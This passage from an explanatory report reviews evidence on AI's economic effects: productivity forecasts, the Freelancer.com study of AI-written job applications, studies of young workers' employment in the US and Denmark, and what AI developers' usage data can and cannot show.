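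The 23% is probably the weakest input. A company that wants computer vision often has to pay for a system built for its own factory, while a law firm can use the same language model as everyone else for a monthly fee. The estimated labour savings also come from early models, and newer ones do much better on tests of paid work.

### When the simple formula stops working

Changing the inputs does not help if the savings are so large that the theorem no longer holds. What matters then is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards something when it becomes cheaper relative to everything else. Under Acemoglu's inputs it hardly matters, since the gain is between 0.67% and 0.77% for any elasticity from zero to 2. But suppose AI makes tasks that account for 5% of costs ten times cheaper:

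| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 45% |

If the elasticity is zero, a laboratory needs one experiment for every hypothesis, so cheaper hypotheses save it some money but cannot replace experiments. If the elasticity is 2, people find more and more uses for the cheap tasks, until those tasks account for about a third of all spending.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside its most important channels, above all research. The essay suggests that productivity growth could double if deep learning let more fields of science make discoveries with computers. The omission is serious because faster research can raise output every year, while a one-time saving raises it only once. But the effect of faster research is very hard to estimate. Scientists who save time with AI are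 already waiting for laboratory space, so their extra ideas may add little for now.

### Higher forecasts and where the spread comes from

Analysts at Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over the ten years after firms widely adopt it. They assumed that AI could do about a quarter of all work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published values into Acemoglu's formula and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points for the United States that year. In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

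| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth per year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | 0.07 points | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton | GDP | About 0.15 points | 1.5% |
| OECD | Total factor productivity | 0.25 to 0.6 points | 2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | Total factor productivity | 0.68 points | 7% |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity | Almost 1.5 points | About 16% |

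The rows are not fully comparable. Labour productivity also rises when companies invest in more equipment per worker, and Goldman Sachs starts counting only once adoption is widespread. But Aghion and Bunel's range shows that different inputs to the same theory can produce most of the spread. The two inputs that can vary most are how much of the exposed work employers will give to AI and how much they will save on it. The first is a forecast of adoption, and the second depends partly on how firms reorganize.

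Above this range, the form of the model starts to matter more than its inputs. If AI can take over nearly all tasks, including research and the design of better AI, there may be no slow human step to limit growth, and some models then produce growth far beyond anything on record. But a few essential tasks that still need people would be enough to limit the whole economy. A prospectus from the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) says such results can be highly sensitive to untested assumptions, including those about adoption, substitution, the movement of workers between jobs, and demand. The trade models got nearly the same things wrong or assumed them away.

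### The first productivity figures

None of these ten-year forecasts has reached its end date, but some early data are available. American labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. That increase is close to what Goldman Sachs predicted and started at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, attributes the rise in US productivity growth mainly to a sharp slowdown in the growth of hours worked, rather than to AI. Output grew at about its old pace. Many firms had kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and the industries that had done this most had the largest slowdowns in hours growth after 2022. Six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude,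 predicted neither that slowdown nor faster productivity growth.

This is good evidence against a large effect by 2024, when the detailed industry data end. It gives little evidence about the effects of the much stronger models that firms have adopted since. Low figures in the first years may also reflect the productivity J-curve.

CSIS also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On this measure, total factor productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026. That equals Acemoglu's annual estimate for AI, but it doesn't confirm his estimate, because the measure covers every influence on productivity. AI could have added half a percentage point while something else offset most of that gain.

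Even ten years of data may not settle whether Acemoglu was right. Total factor productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more between years, so an extra 0.07 points a year would be almost impossible to tell apart from zero. Goldman Sachs's forecast is easier to refute, because an extra 1.5 points a year for a decade would be easy to detect.

Governments can't wait that long. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, added an adjustment for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time. According to CSIS, each 0.1 percentage point of annual productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. If the recent productivity gains turn out to be temporary, the government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than it expects.

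Economists can check the inputs to these forecasts long before they can check the totals. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the median expert on its AI panel expected generative AI to assist about 18% of American work hours in 2030. Surveys can track that share every year. They could also ask employers which tasks they have given to AI and how much they save on each. Economists could then base Acemoglu's 23% and 27% estimates on records of office work instead of a study of computer vision and two studies of early chatbots.

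## Application letters and entry-level jobs since language models

People began using language models early on to write job applications, and economists have detailed records of what happened next on one online marketplace. The evidence on entry-level jobs is much harder to interpret, and economists still disagree about it four years after ChatGPT's release.

### Why a tailored letter used to inform employers

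Employers can't easily see how good an applicant is, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an able applicant can still be believed, by doing something a weak applicant would find harder, which is called signalling. Spence's main example was education, but a letter written for a specific job can work the same way.

Suppose a coding job leaves the winner $100 better off, and a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of winning it from 2% to 6%. The letter is then worth $4 to the applicant. An able coder quickly sees what the client needs and spends time worth $2 on the letter, while a weak one would have to spend time worth $6, so only able coders write tailored letters. If five of a client's twenty applications are tailored, the client knows to read those five.

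If a language model writes the letter for a few cents, all twenty applicants send a tailored one, and the client might as well choose at random. An evaluator who tested the model on one weak coder's letter would correctly report an improvement. That coder would also have a better chance of getting the job, as long as the other applicants didn't have the model. Once they all have it, fifteen of the letters are better than before, but the client knows less about the applicants.

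### What happened on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect in the internal records of Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business (*What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*) that clients receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them.

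To measure tailoring, the researchers had one of Meta's Llama models compare each proposal with the job post and answer nine questions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has understood the goal of the job, and count double. The other four cover general qualities, such as relevant experience and correct English. A proposal that nearly copies another by the same worker gets no points for tailoring. The final score runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

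The site also recorded how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. The same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer, and workers who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Clients responded to the tailoring, but the four general qualities had no clear effect on whom they hired.

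In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a button that writes proposals for them. The later scores and hiring estimates in the table come from March to July 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average score of proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score with the site's AI tool | | 11.9 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a typical step up in score | $26 | $15 |
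| Price cut that helps as much as a typical step up in reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Higher score predicts a five-star job | Yes | No |

A "typical step" here is one standard deviation. Proposals' scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. Clients paid less for a high score than they used to because they could no longer use it to tell who had made an effort. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

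These comparisons don't show who lost work as a result, because language models also changed how fast people code and which jobs clients post. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers choose their prices and effort and how clients choose among workers. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the letters and left everything else unchanged. In this simulation, clients hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

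Able workers lose partly because they can't easily compete on price. They tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better-paid work elsewhere. Clients also can't identify them from their profiles, because visible characteristics such as reputation and country explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. The average winning price falls by 5%, which roughly compensates clients for the weaker work, so clients might report few complaints in a survey.

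The 19% loss comes from a simulation and may be too high for the real market. In the simulation, clients learn nothing from letters, while real clients in 2024 still gave them some weight. Simulated clients also can't develop new ways to find good workers. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out the doubling of applications, which makes able workers harder to find.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a second study of the same site, found that workers with access to the writing tool got more replies from clients. Across the market, however, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 51%. The study found no evidence of a change in wages or in how many job posts led to a hire. The hiring result fits the simulation, in which the share of posts that lead to a hire falls by only 1.5%. The damage in the simulation is mostly that clients choose workers less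 well, which a count of hires doesn't measure.

### How employers have responded

As the table shows, clients on Freelancer.com began to rely more on reputation. On Upwork, however, the UCLA study found that job history and client ratings had become worse predictors of who got hired. The Upwork study covers more kinds of work and almost two more years, so both results may be right. But even someone who correctly predicted that letters would lose their value could easily have been wrong about what would replace them.

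A firm may have to choose from 250 or more candidates for one role, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which language models improved applicants' letters, especially the weaker ones, without winning them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves, which only helps if recruiters can tell which letters those are.

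More companies are holding interviews in person to counter cheating, according to a news report linked by The Dangerous Economist (2025), an economics blog. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that year that the company would bring back at least one in-person round. By August 2026, *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) was describing an AI arms race in hiring. When applications take little effort to write, employers have a reason to sort them with software, which gives applicants a reason to have a model tailor their applications to that software.

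Each replacement for the letter has a drawback. An in-person interview takes an afternoon of the firm's time and may require the applicant to travel, so a firm with 250 candidates can only do it for a few. Reputation is easy to check but favours people who already have one. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won a job on the site. Outside freelance markets, most people without a work history are young, so losing the letter could make it harder for young people to get hired, even in jobs that AI can't do.

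### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence that young people are being hired less comes from the payroll company ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment had changed in each since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They first published their results in August 2025 and have since added almost a year of data.

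Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now employ about 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed in 2022). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The shortfall has grown since July 2025, when it was 15%. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they don't belong in the same series as the 19%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main results monthly on a public dashboard.

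The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, since the rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs also fell. Base pay has changed little. Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations and found that the gap hardly changes when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, or when they adjust for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. The interest-rate adjustment relies on rate changes before 2020, which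 mainly affected industries that produce goods, so it may not capture the effect on office work. But interest rates have since peaked and fallen, and the gap has kept growing.

The pandemic also affected the figures. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022. A correction of over-hiring should have stopped roughly there, so it poorly explains the other 17 points.

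The most difficult objection concerns education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After an adjustment for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference is 9 points and only weakly significant. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, its effects should be concentrated in graduate jobs, and the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if closed schools and online classes left recent graduates less well prepared, the 18-point figure includes damage from the pandemic. The payroll records don't show which of these explanations is right.

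The result also depends on which data the researchers use. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too little to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed occupations. Part of the disagreement may come from the bureau's recent changes to its population estimates. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average firm. If start-ups have hired some of the young people whom these firms no longer take on, the payroll study misses those hires and overstates the overall loss.

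### The Danish study

Exposure scores don't show whether an employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard collected that information in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the latest version of a study they first circulated in 2025. With the national statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, law, teaching and software development. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's job, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

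Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who adopted chatbots with the change among those who didn't. If earnings rose by 6% in both groups, the estimated effect of chatbots is zero, whatever caused the 6%. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were so close to zero that the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day.

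The study also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost early-career workers at about the same rates as other workplaces, so they did not drive the decline.

Work inside these firms did change. Among chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces with an active policy on chatbots, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing the output or adapting the tools to the firm's procedures. Humlum and Vestergaard see this as the early part of a productivity J-curve. If they are right, the lack of an effect on jobs by 2024 is weak evidence about what will happen once firms finish reorganizing.

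### Why the studies disagree

Other recent reviews are closer to the Danish findings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve describe the labour-market effects so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They accept evidence of some effect on early-career workers and think most of the transition is probably still to come. In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

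*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when the researchers included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

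| Data | Comparison | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American payrolls | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| Danish survey and official records | Workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No difference in employment |
| American household survey | Recent graduates and two other groups | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |

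These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll study, but doesn't count as unemployed in the household survey. A measure that covers workers of all ages, like the Yale lab's, could also easily miss a shortfall among young workers. Those aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups make up only about 4% of the employees in the payroll study, so their whole shortfall comes to less than 1% of the jobs.

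The Danish records also stop 18 months before the American payroll data, and AI models improved a great deal in that time. But timing can't explain the whole difference, because by the end of 2024 the American gap was already large and Denmark had a decline of its own. Danish labour law is also an unlikely cause. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that hiring and firing cost employers about as little in Denmark as in the United States.

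Remote work remains a serious rival explanation. A manager may be reluctant to train a beginner over video calls, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and young people's jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. But Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether their occupation allowed remote work.

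### When AI also affects the comparison group

All of these comparisons assume that AI does not affect the comparison group, but in Denmark it did. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with their pupils' use of it. The study therefore compares workplaces with more AI to workplaces with less.

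Competition can cause a larger error. Suppose clients start drafting simple contracts with AI, and every law firm cuts its junior jobs by 10%, whether or not it uses AI. The Danish method would give an effect of zero. If the firms with AI instead took customers from the others, as in the earlier example of twenty firms, AI would appear to protect junior jobs. Firms may also hire fewer juniors because they expect to buy AI later, but the method would still count them as non-adopters.

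The American comparison can err in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations. Employers in the first group then hire ten fewer, and those ten find jobs in the second. The totals are now 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although the same number of young people have jobs. The actual figures look somewhat like this, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll study fell by only 1.9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful increase in workers switching between the groups, but a graduate who starts as a care worker, and would once have started as a programmer, doesn't count as switching.

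That graduate may still be worse off, so the gap can matter even if total employment doesn't fall. But the 19% doesn't measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed.

The Danish study is good evidence that, up to the end of 2024, chatbots were not replacing many juniors at the firms that encouraged their use, but it is much weaker evidence about the whole market. The American study shows convincingly that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind at ADP's larger clients, though its evidence that AI is the cause is weaker. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, because the decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. The available evidence isn't enough to estimate AI's share precisely.

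### What would settle the question

The researchers agree on more than the headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses and say their results are not estimates of what AI has caused. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that young people's employment has fallen in exposed occupations and that chatbots are changing how people work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, which is fair about whether AI caused the employment gap but less fair about whether the gap exists.

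The right response depends on the cause. If high interest rates were responsible, the jobs should come back as rates fall. If managers don't want to train beginners remotely, they could bring them into the office. If AI now does the work that juniors used to learn from, neither lower rates nor a return to the office would help much, and colleges and employers would need another way to train people.

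Better employment data would settle part of the dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like monthly records that cover every employer and include each worker's age and occupation. A 2026 study by Lee Tucker at the Census Bureau comes fairly close. It uses government records that give age and industry, but not occupation, and finds a similar pattern among young workers. The California AI-Unemployment Tracker, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), uses unemployment insurance claims, which can show layoffs quickly. But someone who has never had a job generally can't claim, so these records will miss most of the effect if employers are simply hiring fewer beginners.

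Even perfect employment records would not show which employers use AI. ADP removes firms' identities before researchers see its data, so researchers can't add that information. As a partial substitute, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their residents use Claude. They found that young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs fell most in the states with the heaviest use, but those states may also have more technology companies and more remote work. Denmark already has records of age, occupation and AI use for the same people. Another round of the Danish survey, linked to records up to 2026, would show whether the firms that adopted AI early have since begun to hire fewer juniors.

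Economists would still have to account for effects on firms that don't use AI. To do that, they need to compare whole towns or industries that adopted it at different times, for reasons unrelated to hiring. Dial telephones allowed this comparison, but AI models don't because they reach everyone at once. Freelancer.com allowed a similar comparison on a small scale. The company had records of the day its writing tool went live, which applications used the tool, and whom each client hired, so researchers could trace the change in letters within about two years. No one has comparable records for a whole country's entry-level jobs.

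## What AI developers' usage data show

Unlike Freelancer.com, the developers of general-purpose models can't see whom their users hire. But their usage data (records of what people do with their models) cover a much larger part of the economy and can reveal adoption within weeks. The best-known public source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, begun in 2025, on how people use Anthropic's Claude models.

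### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that lets Anthropic's analysts compile the index without reading conversations. A model first identifies each conversation's topic, and software groups similar topics. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance to narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. The system put 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations, whose topics the researchers knew, in the right category, though real conversations are probably messier.

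To protect privacy, Clio prompts its model to leave out private details, drops groups that come from too few accounts, and runs a final check to remove any summary that still contains private information. Anything that could identify a small organization, such as a business with 15 employees, counts as private. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups, but the method does not mathematically guarantee privacy.

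For the first edition of the index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to tasks in the O*NET database. Because O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, Claude matched each conversation by starting from broad groups of tasks and narrowing down to the closest one. Claude also sorted the conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation, in which the model does the task, and three as augmentation, in which it assists.

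| Pattern | Counts as | Example from contract work |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Draft a lease from these terms" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The user pastes in each error that a document checker finds until none are left |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user asks for a draft and then for a stricter clause |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks what an indemnity is |
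| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check a finished draft |

### From the first edition to the latest

In the first edition, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% automation. About 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and 4% in at least three-quarters. But a task counted once it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts, so these shares measure how widely people had tried Claude and are a poor measure of how much of the work it did. Use was lower in healthcare and higher in science than expected from exposure scores.

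Later editions covered more products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that in September 2025, 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface, which connects the model to their own software, followed automation patterns. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added measures of skill, task complexity, autonomy, success and purpose. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that augmentation had by then fallen to 52% of use on the Claude site.

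That fall is hard to interpret because people also move between products. Suppose 1,000 people draft contracts on the site, and 480 delegate the whole task while 520 work through it with Claude. If 240 of the delegators switch to a separate agent product, augmentation on the site rises from 52% to 68%, even though nobody has changed how much they delegate. Since agents became much more popular in 2025, the real shift towards automation may have been larger than five points.

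The categories are also hard to tell apart. Handa and colleagues' example of augmentation is a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then asks for concrete metrics to be added. In the June 2026 edition, an example of automation is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. A change of a few points could easily come from how the classifier treats such cases.

Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, but for the latest, the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously, which makes it possible to see changes from day to day. Tax questions, for example, were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A new classifier labels what Claude produced, most often explanations (17% of conversations) and documents or reports (15%).

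The edition also shows that delegation varies between products. The median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code even when both products used the same model. The product may cause the difference, or people who like to delegate may choose Claude Code.

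On tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude wrote more and users sent more messages. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. That is true of the user, but a law partner who spends an hour exchanging messages with Claude may be doing so instead of giving the work to an associate.

Anthropic acknowledges that "usage data only carries so much information", so it surveyed users and linked about 9,700 users' answers to their conversations. People who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. More than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The sample is unusual, though, because about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. A survey of current users is also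 likely to miss many of the people who never got hired.

### OpenAI's usage research

OpenAI began with a broad study of consumers, *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025), which found that most conversations concerned everyday tasks. Its recent publications are narrower and more frequent. With *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), the company released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which researchers can download and match to other economic indicators. Like the first study, these data cover only consumers, so they would miss a law firm that pays for a business account.

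Johnston, Holtz and colleagues included organizations in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, their study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. They found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens (small pieces of text) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The number of contracts may have grown far less, because an agent can generate many tokens while planning and checking a single document.

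In December, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reported that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. Use had grown faster where scores on GDPval, a benchmark of paid work, had improved more. This is some of the best evidence so far that such a benchmark can help predict adoption, but it doesn't cover what firms do after they adopt a model.

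OpenAI's data don't fully support some of its titles. For example, *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) is based on at least four million Americans who used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Their conversations can't show whether any of them would otherwise have hired someone.

### One contract in the data

Suppose a trainee at a small law firm asks Claude for a supply agreement and then for a stricter termination clause. She copies the result into a document, and a partner corrects it. If she uses the firm's business account, the first edition would have left the conversation out, because Anthropic excluded business customers. If she uses her own account, Clio briefly summarizes the conversation, and Claude matches the summary to one of a lawyer's tasks and labels the conversation augmentation.

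| What happened | What the data contain |
|---|---|
| A user had a contract drafted and revised | One contract-drafting task, labelled augmentation |
| The user was a trainee at a law firm | Nothing, since a shopkeeper's request would look the same |
| The partner rewrote two clauses | Nothing, since this happened outside the chat |
| The firm cut its price by a third | Nothing |
| The firm took on 15 more clients and hired one trainee fewer | Perhaps more conversations like this one |
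| A rival that uses another developer's model lost those clients | Nothing |

The label accurately describes the trainee's conversation but could mislead a reader about the firm. An office where Claude assists every lawyer may have stopped recruiting, and one where Claude drafts whole contracts may be growing. New kinds of work are also hard to find in the index because the O*NET list is fixed. If the trainee's job becomes checking AI drafts all day, the list may have no task that fits.

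Some of this information was never in the conversation, and Clio removes other parts to protect the firm's privacy, which also reduces the evidence about adaptation. To learn whether the firm hired fewer trainees, for example, someone would need the removed details to connect its conversations to its payroll.

### Adding other records

In March 2026, Anthropic tried to fill the gap by comparing official employment figures with "observed exposure", a measure of how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. According to Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), the company found only limited evidence of an effect on employment.

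In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's own staff. Anthropic was processing more contracts and producing more code per person, and by August its AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The share of technical hires who were junior fell from 27% to 9%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

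The number of juniors hired has probably fallen along with their share of technical hires, because openings for junior technical roles have dropped sharply since December 2025. The falling share alone doesn't show this, since 27% of 100 hires and 9% of 300 are both 27 people. Anthropic has grown quickly, so part of the change in share could come from hiring more experienced staff.

The most useful evidence on adaptation came from 66 interviews conducted for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from leaving roles empty after people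 resigned, so a count of layoffs would include neither.

Nine of the companies had cut outsourcing, including legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. When a manufacturer stops sending contracts to a law firm, the jobs disappear at the law firm, which may never have used Claude and was not interviewed. Huxiu also describes law firms where junior and senior lawyers now review AI drafts together so that the juniors still learn to judge a contract, an arrangement that a classifier of conversations could not have found.

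Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". Companies that pay for Claude and agree to discuss it have probably reorganized more than most. The managers also had to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI, so the attribution problem applies here too.

### Publication by the companies

The strongest argument for relying on developers is that nobody else has the records. Survey respondents can report how often they use AI, but few would remember how many prompts they needed for a blog post. Developers also publish quickly. Anthropic linked its survey to conversations from mid-May to early June 2026 and published the results that June, whereas the data in the Danish study published in 2026 end in December 2024.

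Usage data can also reveal changes that official statistics and payroll records would miss. OpenAI's researchers found that workers can come to use AI regularly for tasks outside their occupation. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that jobs could broaden in this way while their titles stay the same.

Outsiders have already used the published figures to reach their own conclusions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to separate occupations in which people mostly automate tasks with Claude from those in which they mostly use it for assistance. CSIS drew on Claude conversations to argue against crediting AI with the recent rise in productivity, a conclusion from which Anthropic gains little.

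This arrangement is weak because each company decides what to study and what to release. Tamkin and colleagues say developers face competitive pressure to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public. What companies do publish can also serve commercial purposes. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), for example, has a "Contact sales" link beside the link to the paper. The Codex paper discloses that two outside academics worked on the study as paid contractors and that OpenAI staff reviewed it.

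Anthropic published the study of its own workforce shortly before an expected stock market listing. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that it was written "from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an independent assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The criticism is fair, but the direction of any bias is unclear. Evidence that AI replaces junior staff may attract investors and employers, but it may also alarm voters and regulators. Selective publication is a more likely problem than false figures and is harder for outsiders to detect.

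### Independent access

Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, argue that AI providers benefit when people assume that AI at work is inevitable, and gain less from transparency. They want developers to be legally required to give researchers access to usage data, so that researchers can check what firms and workers report about their own adoption. The article follows a workshop in Brussels where economists, civil servants and civil society groups ranked what Europe should track. The participants' top priorities were junior vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firms' structure, and labour's share of GDP. Of these, usage data are directly relevant only to AI exposure and adoption by occupation.

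Access to usage data would let outsiders choose the questions, combine data from several developers, and test the classifiers, including whether Claude classifies its own conversations reliably. If a law firm switches from Claude to ChatGPT, its use appears to stop in Anthropic's records and start in OpenAI's, and neither company can tell that it is the same firm.

Privacy is the best objection to sharing usage data with researchers. People tell these models about their health and their employers' secrets, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information even from summaries like Clio's. But researchers don't need copies of the conversations. They could write queries for the developer to run on its own computers and receive only totals for large groups. Anthropic already links survey answers to usage under similar protections. To study hiring, a statistics office would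 also have to match those totals to payrolls by industry and region, or ask firms for permission to match their individual records.

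## Proposals for public monitoring and the UK's AI Economics Institute

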